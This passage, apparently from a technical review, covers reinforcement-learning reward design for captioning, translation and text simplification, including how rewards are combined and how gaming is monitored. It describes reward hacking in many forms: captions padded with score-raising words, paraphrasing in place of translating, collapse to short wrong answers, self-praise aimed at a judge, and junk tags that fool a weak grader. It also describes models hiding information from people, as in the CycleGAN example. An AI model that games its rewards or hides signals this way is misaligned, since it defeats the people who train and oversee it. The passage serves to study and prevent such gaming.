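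Some evidence supports using image reconstruction to measure caption quality. In *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation*, Cui, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared the pixels, overall content, objects and layout of original images with those of images regenerated from captions. Their score had a rank correlation of 0.556 with expert ratings of captions, compared with 0.512 for CLIP-S. But they combined the comparisons using a small network trained on human ratings, an advantage CLIP-S did not have.

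Regeneration can also supply preference data for training. Bahng and colleagues (2025) had eleven models caption the same images, ranked the captions by how closely the regenerated images matched the originals, and collected 398,000 preference pairs for DPO. Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, used the similarity directly as a GRPO reward, with eight captions per image and 83,000 everyday photographs. They compared their method with Bahng and colleagues' data and with RICO-Flash, a captioner trained on captions that GPT-4o had corrected after seeing the regenerated image. All the models in the table started from Qwen2-VL-7B:

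| Training | Image generator | CompreCap | CAPability | CapsBench | MMHal (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.73 | 70.47 | 74.17 | 3.85 |
| Bahng and colleagues' pairs | Stable Diffusion 3 | 62.03 | 70.59 | 74.27 | 3.95 |
| RICO-Flash | FLUX.1-dev | 62.93 | 68.83 | 75.30 | 3.92 |
| CycleCap | Stable Diffusion 3 | 63.06 | 72.95 | 76.38 | 4.02 |
| CycleCap | FLUX.1-dev | 63.64 | 73.73 | 77.25 | 4.02 |

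The first three tests measure how completely and correctly captions describe images, and MMHal measures how well they avoid invented content. CycleCap's gains are small but appear on all four tests, none of which uses image regeneration. The three smaller models that Krestenitis and colleagues trained also improved on every test. Training took 270 to 430 GPU-hours because every sample requires generating a new image.

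### Failures of the generator and private codes

A regeneration reward can only teach the policy to mention what the generator can draw. In a test by Yang and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev scored 34.48 out of 100 for rendering text and 27.52 for prompts that require logical reasoning. A caption that quotes a shop sign exactly may therefore earn no more than one that ignores the sign. The generator also fills in typical details when the caption omits them. If it draws bananas yellow by default, the policy loses no reward for leaving out the colour of a yellow banana, although it should lose some for not mentioning that a banana is green.

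Chance also affects the reward, since the generator starts from random noise. Krestenitis and colleagues used the same random seed for all captions of an image, which makes the comparison fairer, but one caption can still happen to suit that seed better than the others. GRPO may then amplify the difference.

The choice of similarity measure can determine whether training helps. Training a two-billion-parameter captioner with DreamSim, which compares both appearance and content, raised its CapsBench score from 69.70 to 72.11. Training with LPIPS, which responds mainly to local structure, lowered it to 64.05 and also lowered the MMHal score. A caption rarely specifies the exact position of every object, so a measure like LPIPS can penalise a good caption because the image generator put a dog on the other side of the picture.

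Two models can also develop a way to pass each other information that people cannot read. In 2017, Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler observed this in CycleGAN, a pair of image networks trained together to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. The networks encoded details of the photographs in the maps as a faint pattern that people could hardly see.

A captioning policy could learn to write captions that look like nonsense to people but make a generator reproduce the image. The closest observed case is the string of words such as "motion" and "ear" that raised CLIP-S. The captions that Krestenitis and colleagues print are ordinary English. Their generator was frozen, so it could not adapt to the policy, and they used a KL penalty. The policy could still find phrases that the generator responds to in unusual ways. A simple check is to regenerate the images with a different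 generator, as they did for their published illustrations, because captions that depend on one generator's quirks should then stop working.

With question answering, the policy cannot encode the letters of the right options, because it never sees the questions and the order of the options changes. It can still write text that is useless to people. Huang and colleagues report that CapRL-3B often ends with remarks such as "This detailed description should provide a pure text model with sufficient information". Such remarks probably don't raise the reward, since they don't help anyone answer a question. The captioner that Xing and colleagues trained with the Qwen judge also mentions "a pure text model", so the phrase may come from a shared prompt. The question-answering reward doesn't discourage these remarks, but Ye and colleagues' reward does, because it counts a statement as correct only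 if it is true and describes something a person could point to in the image.

### False details

A question-answering reward gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so the policy loses nothing by guessing. Suppose the policy cannot make out the colour of a mug and its best guess is right 40% of the time. On a question about the colour, including the guess in the caption scores 0.4 on average, while leaving it out scores zero. Subtracting a point for wrong answers would lower the average for guessing to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so leaving the colour out would score better. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a judge prompt with a similar aim, which tells the judge to penalise invented content more than omissions.

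Neither change catches the church clock in the market example, because no question covers it. Tang and colleagues saw this problem when they trained with question answering alone, as the captions became markedly less correct late in training while the reward kept rising. They added a second reward, in which a model splits the caption into statements and checks each against the image. They also drew the questions from several models to cover more of the image. The decline isn't inevitable, since Yang and colleagues' image captioner did not become less factual, but their accuracy reward would not have prevented it.

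Regenerating the image from the caption gives some protection against made-up details, since an invented clock would probably appear in the new image and make it less similar to the original. This protection is weak for small objects, and there is none for anything that cannot be drawn. In one published example, CycleCap's caption for a coral reef ends with a remark about "the connection between humans and the natural world".

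### Video

For video, Yang and colleagues kept the question-answering reward and added questions about time, such as when a man first opens a door. They also gave a small format reward for captions whose timestamps were valid and in order. They trained the policy first on images, so that it learned to describe objects before following events, and then on 20,000 sets of video questions, mostly about clips shorter than 30 seconds. This worked better than training on video alone (26.1 compared with 25.0 on three video tests).

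The captions also helped to train other video models. A four-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 45.9 on eight tests, compared with 39.6 when trained on captions from GPT-4o. About four fifths of that gain came from three tests of locating events in time, where explicit timestamps obviously help.

But the captions became less accurate as they became more complete. On one set of videos, the share of reference details they covered rose from 33.4% to 45.4%, while precision fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to true details missing from the references and partly to errors that come with longer text.

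*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewards precision and coverage separately. A model checks each claim in the caption against the video and matches the true ones with claims in a reference caption. True claims absent from the reference get half credit. In an early version, the policy could therefore raise its coverage score by adding correct but redundant details. Suppose a caption matches three of four reference claims, for a coverage of 3/4, or 0.75. Seven extra true claims would raise this to (3 + 3.5)/(4 + 3.5), or 0.87. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues cap the number of extra claims counted at the number of missing reference claims. In this example the cap is one, which gives a coverage of 3.5/4.5, or 0.78.

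### Brevity and purpose

A caption with no false details can still be useless to the person who needs it. One of the CapRL captions that Xing and colleagues present as a success describes a photograph of a couple on a garden bench. The caption has eleven numbered headings, describes the flag behind the couple under two of them, mentions a drain in the paving, and suggests that some plants are "green onions or garlic chives". A text-only model can pick out the relevant details from such a list, but a blind person using a screen reader has to listen from the beginning. At 150 words a minute, a caption of 2,048 tokens would take about ten minutes.

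What a caption should include also depends on why someone is reading it. A person following a news story may only need to know who is in the photograph, while someone buying a second-hand coat needs to know about the stain on the sleeve. A model that sees only the image cannot tailor its questions to the reader's purpose, and a reward based on regenerating the image may give more weight to a large wall than to a small stain.

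Question answering is easier to adapt. Designers can collect questions from the intended readers, give the important ones more weight, and let the answering model read only the first 100 words, so that anything later adds nothing to the reward. A length limit can also separate good captioners from ones that only write long captions. When Huang and colleagues asked for captions of at most 100 words, their 7B captioner beat its starting model by 12% on CaptionQA and also beat a 32B model without their training. With limits of 400 to 600 words, it only matched the larger model.

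## Combining several rewards into one

Most useful rewards have several parts, and the way a designer merges their scores determines what the policy can trade away.

Suppose a policy rewrites a medical leaflet in plainer language and generates four samples, A to D. One scorer measures readability and another measures how well the sample keeps the meaning, both from 0 to 1. The last two rows of the table use a minimum of 0.75 for meaning:

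| Rule | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | A, C, B, D |
| Meaning | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 | D, B, C, A |
| Sum | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 0.92 | A, C, B, D |
| Product | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.08 | A, C, B, D |
| Harmonic mean | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.18 | A, C, B, D |
| Guardrail: total is 0 below the minimum | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.92 | B, D, then A and C tied |
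| Threshold: readability counts only above the minimum | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.92 | B, D, C, A |

### Sums, products and harmonic means

Summing the rewards lets the policy trade one quality for another at a fixed rate. A perfectly readable text that has lost all its meaning scores 1.00, the same as B. Weights change the rate, but the policy can still give up all of one quality if it gains enough of the other.

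*Keep it Simple* multiplies its scores, so a text that scores zero on one of them scores zero overall, and halving any one score halves the total. *SAIL-RL* (2025) compares a product with an average for three rewards, one each for the decision to reason at length, the reasoning itself and the final answer. With the average, a model could make up for bad reasoning with a correct answer.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each response's quality score by its diversity score, which is the share of other responses to the same prompt that differ from it in meaning. They didn't add the scores because the scales differed and one score might have dominated. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the product gave 5.49 distinct answers on a novelty test, compared with 2.08 when trained on quality alone, and its win rate on AlpacaEval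 2.0 was 55.2% rather than 48.7%.

The harmonic mean of readability $R$ and meaning $M$ is $2RM/(R+M)$. It penalizes imbalance more than a product does. For example, scores of 1.0 and 0.1 have a slightly higher product than two scores of 0.3 (0.10 versus 0.09), but a lower harmonic mean (0.18 versus 0.30).

Neither rule changes the order of the leaflet samples, because readability varies ninefold between them and meaning by only 17%. To give meaning more influence in a product, the designer has to raise its score to a power. Multiplying the score by a weight would scale all four products equally, and GRPO's normalisation would cancel the scaling.

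### Guardrails and thresholds

With a guardrail, a high score on another reward cannot make up for falling below the minimum, but above the minimum the policy can still trade one reward for another. A guardrail may also leave every sample with zero reward. If the minimum in the leaflet example were 0.85, all four samples would score zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. If samples below the minimum lost only the readability reward, they would score 0.70, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.82, and the policy would still learn to keep the meaning.

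Combining several guardrails often produces groups in which no sample passes them all. If 60% of outputs pass each of five independent guardrails, only 8% pass all five, and a group of eight has a 52% chance of containing no passing sample. Such groups also weaken the training signal from the rest of the batch. In a training run described in *Selective Rollout* (2026), about 40% of samples had an advantage of exactly zero but still counted in the average that set the size of the update. Removing some of these groups early made the gradient about 16% larger.

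A designer can avoid most empty groups by setting the minimum at a level the starting model already passes fairly often. With a pass rate of 20%, a group of eight contains both passes and failures 83% of the time.

Speech generation provides a good case for a guardrail. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, trained a model to speak lines from Chinese dramas in character. Their style score $s$ uses a fixed audio model, which hears the generated speech and then predicts the original actor's recording of the same line. The score is the average log-probability of that recording's audio tokens. A speech recogniser also transcribes the output, and $e$ is its character error rate against the script. The reward is

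$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & e > 0.2 \\ s + 15 - 10e & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant 15 is essential because log-probabilities are negative, here around −4.7. Without it, an unintelligible output with a reward of zero would score higher than every intelligible one. The same mistake is possible with any reward made only of penalties, such as Qiu and colleagues' reward for medical answers.

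With the constant, perfectly intelligible speech of typical style receives a reward of about 10.3, speech at the error limit receives 8.3, and anything worse receives zero. Below the limit, each additional percentage point of errors lowers the reward by 0.1, slightly more than the entire improvement in style from training.

The error rate fell from 3.3% to 1.1% during training, and human ratings for style and role-play rose from 3.18 to 3.58 out of 5. When Ren and colleagues trained on style alone, the style score rose further, but the policy added repetitive sounds to the ends of lines. The error rate reached 61%, and the human rating fell to 1.15. Training on intelligibility alone produced flat speech, rated 2.33. The style-only run removed both the guardrail and the gradual penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much the guardrail contributed. The starting model's error rate was also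 low, so probably few groups scored all zeros.

### Why GRPO favours the reward that varies most

In the leaflet example, the sum produces GRPO advantages of 1.12, −0.86, 0.86 and −1.12. Readability alone would produce 1.13, −0.85, 0.85 and −1.13, so the meaning score has almost no effect.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, explain this with a formula. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of reward $R_i$ and $\sigma$ that of the sum. For large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is

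$$\mathrm{corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. In the leaflet group, where the two rewards conflict, the correlations are 1.00 for readability and −1.00 for meaning. Training on the sum would therefore make the samples that best keep the meaning less probable, even though the sum weights the two rewards equally. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change these correlations, because it rescales every advantage in the group by the same factor.

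The fix in MO-GRPO is to standardise each reward within the group before adding:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

Each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is about 0.71 for two rewards. A reward's scale no longer matters, so a score from 0 to 100 has the same influence as one from 0 to 1.

For the leaflet, the standardised scores for A, B, C and D are 1.13, −0.85, 0.85 and −1.13 for readability, and −1.18, 0.78, −0.78 and 1.18 for meaning. The totals are −0.05, −0.06, 0.06 and 0.05, which changes the order to C, D, A, B. Within this group, standardising has the same effect on the order as giving meaning a weight of 6.9. The two rewards almost cancel, so the totals are close to zero and the group hardly changes the policy.

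### The translation experiments

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about three billion parameters to translate English into readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, for translation quality, and jReadability, a Japanese readability score. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with the starting model's, taking both accuracy and readability into account:

| Model | Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate |
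|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered translation quality for all three models. The judge still preferred the GRPO translations from Sarashina and Qwen to the originals, but not those from Llama. In a published example, the Llama policy paraphrased the source in simple English instead of translating it, and scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO version was in clumsy Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

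Ichihara and colleagues counted wrong-language outputs only for Llama's translations into Chinese, where a different readability scorer replaced jReadability. The test set has 997 segments, but a language detector recognised only 851 of the human reference translations as Chinese, so it appears to have missed some genuine Chinese. The researchers divided the number of outputs recognised as Chinese by 851 and subtracted the result from one, which only approximates the share of outputs in the wrong language. This figure was 14.7% before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO, and these differences are too large for detector errors to explain.

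A simple patch to GRPO worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. When the readability scorer gave a very bad score to any output that the detector didn't recognise as Chinese, GRPO's wrong-language figure fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's win rate was 71.7% without the patch and 74.0% with it. Designers should therefore close a known loophole directly, as standardising is more useful against loopholes that nobody has found yet.

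Another test combined a learned reward model that favours long answers with a score for matching the length of a reference text. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, much as the totals cancel in the leaflet example. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result for conflicting goals, but it also means that the training achieved little. They used no human raters and never combined more than two rewards on a language task.

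### GDPO and the cost of standardising

*GDPO*, a 2026 NVIDIA paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues, also standardises each reward separately, but for a different reason. With two samples and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the better sample passes one more check than the other or two more. Standardising separately gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so the policy learns more from the larger difference.

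GDPO also allows a weight for each standardised reward. Unlike MO-GRPO, it has a final step that standardises the totals over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the advantages from growing as designers add rewards. Some runs without this step failed to converge. Because every total in the batch is divided by the same number, the tiny leaflet totals would stay small compared with those from prompts where the rewards agree.

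On a test of calling software tools, Liu and colleagues raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The model used the correct format in 80.7% of outputs with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a version of GRPO that omits division by the standard deviation, the model reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format.

The drawback is that GRPO's tendency to magnify small differences now applies to each reward separately. Meaning scores of 0.757, 0.762, 0.758 and 0.763 would give the same totals as the original leaflet scores, although differences that small are probably noise. Even with the original scores, raising A's meaning score from 0.70 to 0.72 would change the totals to 0.14, −0.08, −0.14 and 0.08, moving C from first place to last.

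Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *CONCUR*. If all eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and one has a length score 0.01 below the rest, that answer's total is −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, where length counts only for correct answers, each wrong answer's total is −1.87. The slightly long correct answer is therefore penalised more than a wrong one.

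Plain GRPO has the same problem whenever only one reward varies within a group, because dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested weights over a tenfold range for a reward that scored an agent's predictions. The reward's effect on the advantages did not consistently rise or fall with its weight, and training collapsed every time. *Learning When to Think* (2026) avoids the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation.

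Standardising each reward separately can also count one quality twice. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out that when rewards are correlated, a weighted sum counts their shared variation once for each reward. If a designer adds a second readability formula that always agrees with the first, and neither is correlated with meaning, the total has a correlation of 0.89 with readability but only 0.45 with meaning. Their method removes the correlations before adding the rewards, but with two rewards it reached a lower training reward than GDPO.

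### When one reward is easier to earn

Rewards should not have equal influence if one matters more and is harder to earn. Suppose a serious attempt at a mathematics problem is right 60% of the time but always long, while a bare guess is always short and never right. With one point each for correctness and brevity, the attempt averages 0.6 and the guess earns 1. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified model of GRPO that training then converges on the guess, even if the policy starts out favouring serious attempts. In their experiments, a small Qwen model learned to reply with an eight-token wrong answer. Standardising the rewards as in MO-GRPO led to the same result.

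Halving the weight on brevity reduces the guess's reward to 0.5, which is enough for this problem but not for one that the model solves only 30% of the time. Li and colleagues likewise found that lower weights delayed the collapse without preventing it, and that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. If brevity counts only when the answer is correct, the guess earns no reward. Under this rule, Qwen3-4B scored 0.581 for solving problems within four attempts, compared with 0.220 when the rewards were summed, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

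Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a seven-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. When the reward was made conditional on correctness, accuracy with GDPO on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the conditional reward's weight also had more predictable results.

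Even with a threshold, once every answer in a group is correct, length alone determines which ones training reinforces. Leng and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model with GDPO on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Removing the conditional rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3.

Their remedy adjusts the standardised secondary scores just enough that a sample with a lower main score never gets a higher secondary score, and all samples with full marks on the main reward get the same secondary score. This raised the mathematics score from 41.3 to 48.8 and the writing score from 62.3 to 68.6. It would be a poor choice if the designer wants shorter correct answers, because it removes that preference among samples with full marks.

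### Choosing the weights

Developers usually tune weights separately for each project. A reasonable start is to sample groups of outputs from the untrained policy, measure how much each reward typically varies within a group, and divide each reward by that amount. Developers can then multiply each result by the importance of its goal. Because the divisors are fixed, a group with almost identical scores doesn't produce large advantages. Ichihara and colleagues tried fixed means and standard deviations estimated from older translation data. The gaming disappeared, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. But the typical variation differed between news, fiction and social media, so one set of divisors may not suit every kind of prompt.

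Translating a weight into an exchange rate also helps. With a weight of 5 on meaning, a loss of 0.02 in meaning cancels a gain of 0.1 in readability. Any weight below 5 leaves the order of the leaflet samples unchanged, and any weight above 7.5 ranks them by meaning alone. Someone who tries only 0.5, 1 and 2 would wrongly conclude that the weight doesn't matter.

Increasing the weight on one reward usually lowers the score on at least one other. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) describes an image generator with rewards for legible text, correct colours and general appeal. Raising the weight on appeal from 1 to 4, 7 and 10 improved appeal but lowered the other two scores.

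The best weights can also change during training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the reward's current average as a fraction of its range. With $\gamma = 1$, a format reward at 95% of its maximum keeps 5% of its weight, while a correctness reward at 40% keeps 60%. The method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests. However, it can leave too much weight on a reward whose maximum is out of reach. If even excellent rewrites score only 0.85 for meaning, that reward keeps at least 15% of its weight, even when the policy has little room left to improve.

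No choice of weights removes a loophole that all the components share. Suppose the policy copies the leaflet and puts a full stop in the middle of every sentence, and the scorers give this text 0.9 for readability and 0.95 for meaning. Both scores are higher than those of the genuine rewrite C (0.8 and 0.72), so every sum with positive weights ranks the chopped text higher, as do the product, the harmonic mean and the standardised total. The chopped text also passes the guardrail. The designer has to change a scorer or add one, such as the fluency score in *Keep it Simple*, so that it ranks the chopped text lower, and give it enough weight to outweigh that text's advantage on the other scores.

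## Detecting gaming during training and side effects outside the rewarded text

Tests before training cannot cover everything a policy might produce, and a text like the chopped leaflet can score well on every part of a reward. Designers therefore also have to monitor the training run.

### What to record

Suppose a policy learns to rewrite medical leaflets, and its reward is the sum of a readability score and a meaning score. As a held-out measure, a fixed model answers 400 questions about the medicines from the rewritten leaflets alone. The log might look like this:

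| Step | Total reward | Readability | Meaning | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 70% |
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 76% |
| 200 | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 79% |
| 300 | 1.64 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 400 | 1.68 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 66% |

The total rises in every row, so only the separate components show that meaning has fallen since step 100 and that readability accounts for all of the later gain. The log should contain raw scores, because GRPO's advantages average zero in every group whether the texts are good or bad. It should also include average length and the share of samples that trigger each guardrail.

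The held-out measure has to differ in kind from the reward. Lexile gave little protection in *Keep it Simple* because it uses some of the same ingredients as the reward. A stronger judge with the same rubric has a similar weakness, because it doesn't score anything the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges grade their medical policies without the rubric. In those grades, overall quality fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale after training with the stronger training judge, and by 2.26 points after training with the weaker one.

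General benchmarks can miss gaming. When Wang and colleagues gave a judge a hidden bonus for self-praise, the policy's score on IFBench fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers, the policy that praised itself scored 10.5 and the one trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happens to reward some of the habits that gaming produces.

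Someone also has to read samples at fixed intervals, using the same prompts each time so that any change comes from the policy. In five of Wang and colleagues' six runs with gaming, the shortcut became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of its onset, so reading every 20 to 50 steps is safer than reading every few hundred. The reader should compare early and late samples side by side, because an answer that ends by praising itself looks harmless until the reader sees that every answer does it.

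The same study tested this with automated readers. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs. An agent found it in all six by comparing early samples with late ones, guessing at a shortcut and then counting how often that shortcut appeared across the log. The agent's best version placed the onset an average of 20 steps from the reference onset, without seeing which bonus the researchers had planted.

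Word counts can reveal habits that a reader overlooks. The designers generate the same number of outputs from the starting model and the current policy, then count how many outputs contain each word. If $a$ outputs from the policy and $b$ from the starting model contain it, a rough test is

$$z = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{a + b}}$$

A rise from 8 outputs to 20 gives a score of 2.3, which about a hundred words in a vocabulary of 10,000 would reach by chance. A rise from 8 to 40 gives 4.6, and a cut-off of 4 should flag fewer than one word by chance. This test would have caught "motion" and "ear" in the captions trained on CLIP. It should include punctuation and formatting marks, and it should compare equal amounts of text, because longer outputs make every word look more common.

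The last step is to stop when the reward keeps rising while held-out quality falls. One bad reading isn't enough to justify stopping, because with 400 questions the share of correct answers has a standard error of about 2 points. The fall from 79% to 74% could therefore be chance, but the fall to 66% could not. The designers should then return to the checkpoint from step 200, which requires saving checkpoints throughout the run. They also need to find out what the policy was doing to raise the reward, since a new run with the same reward will probably end the same way.

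### Why quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies on a smaller model's scores and checked the results with the large model, whose score they called the gold reward.

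The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting value at about 148. Quality therefore falls more slowly than it rises, and a policy can be well past its best while still being better than the starting model. A designer who compares only the first and last checkpoints would miss this.

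Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

A falling gold reward means that the policy has learned to produce outputs that the scorer systematically overrates. Random errors in the scorer cannot explain the fall. If the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting outputs by score still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. When noise and quality have equal variance, quality rises on average by half as much as the score.

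Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not increase the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Rubric Dropout* reports the same rise and fall for rubric rewards. GPT-4o-mini graded the training samples, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

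The size of the gap between two judges' scores is weak evidence of gaming, because one judge may simply be stricter. One score falling while the other rises is better evidence, because a fixed difference in strictness cannot cause that. The stronger judge's own errors may still have changed as the policy changed, which is one reason to read the answers as well.

Randomly dropping criteria during training mostly slowed the decline. On the medical questions, the best checkpoints scored between 30.6% and 31.5% with or without this change, so stopping near step 240 would have worked about as well. But to know when to stop, a team has to pay for the stronger judge.

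How far a policy can safely go also depends on how much data the scorer learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of human comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of quality among outputs and $p$ the share of all possible outputs that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, more optimisation brings no benefit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that limit by only about 2.3. The predicted dependence on $M$ closely matched experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, although these experiments selected or reweighted existing outputs instead of training a policy. A readability formula is not learned from human comparisons, so this result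 gives no safe limit on $K$ for it, and the designer has to measure where quality peaks.

### Gradient regularisation

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the movement is useful. Ackermann and colleagues propose a penalty on something else. They argue that gaming often exploits a sharp peak in the reward, where a small change in the output, such as an extra bracket, raises the score a great deal. A genuinely good answer should still score well after a small change. Their method therefore maximises

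$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the policy's average reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is large where the reward changes steeply, so the penalty steers training towards flatter regions. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program moves the parameters slightly along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one of their experiments this added 90 milliseconds to each update, while generating the samples took 7.4 seconds.

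The table compares the method with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. The chat rows give the win rate against reference answers, and the others give accuracy on the GSM8K word problems:

| Task and reward | Model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
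| Chat, learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Word problems, rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Word problems, rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Word problems, judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Word problems, judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence because their accuracies come from comparing answers with the known solutions, whereas in the chat experiments GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and graded the results. In those two rows, the judge was a small model that accepted wrong answers even though it was given the correct one. Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to add unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger one ended far below its starting accuracy.

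With rule-based rewards, the gradient penalty made the 0.5B policy follow the required format slightly less often but solve more problems. Without the penalty, the policy focused on the format reward, which was easier to earn.

Replacing the reference model at intervals, as DeepSeek did for R1, has a related effect. The gradient shrinks once the reward stops rising, so each new stage starts from a flatter region. For a one-billion-parameter model, these replacements raised the win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%.

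Logging the size of the gradient is also useful, because in the judge experiment the gradient grew just as gaming began. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that a scorer may also have flat regions where it is wrong, and there the penalty could encourage gaming while the logged gradient stayed small. The full-stop loophole may be such a region, because a text chopped into fragments keeps its low reading grade however its words change. A small gradient is therefore only weak evidence that a model isn't gaming a readability reward.

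### Habits that spread to other prompts

All of these checks look at the text that earns the reward, but training can also change other text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for one optional personality left a habit in several generations of models.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

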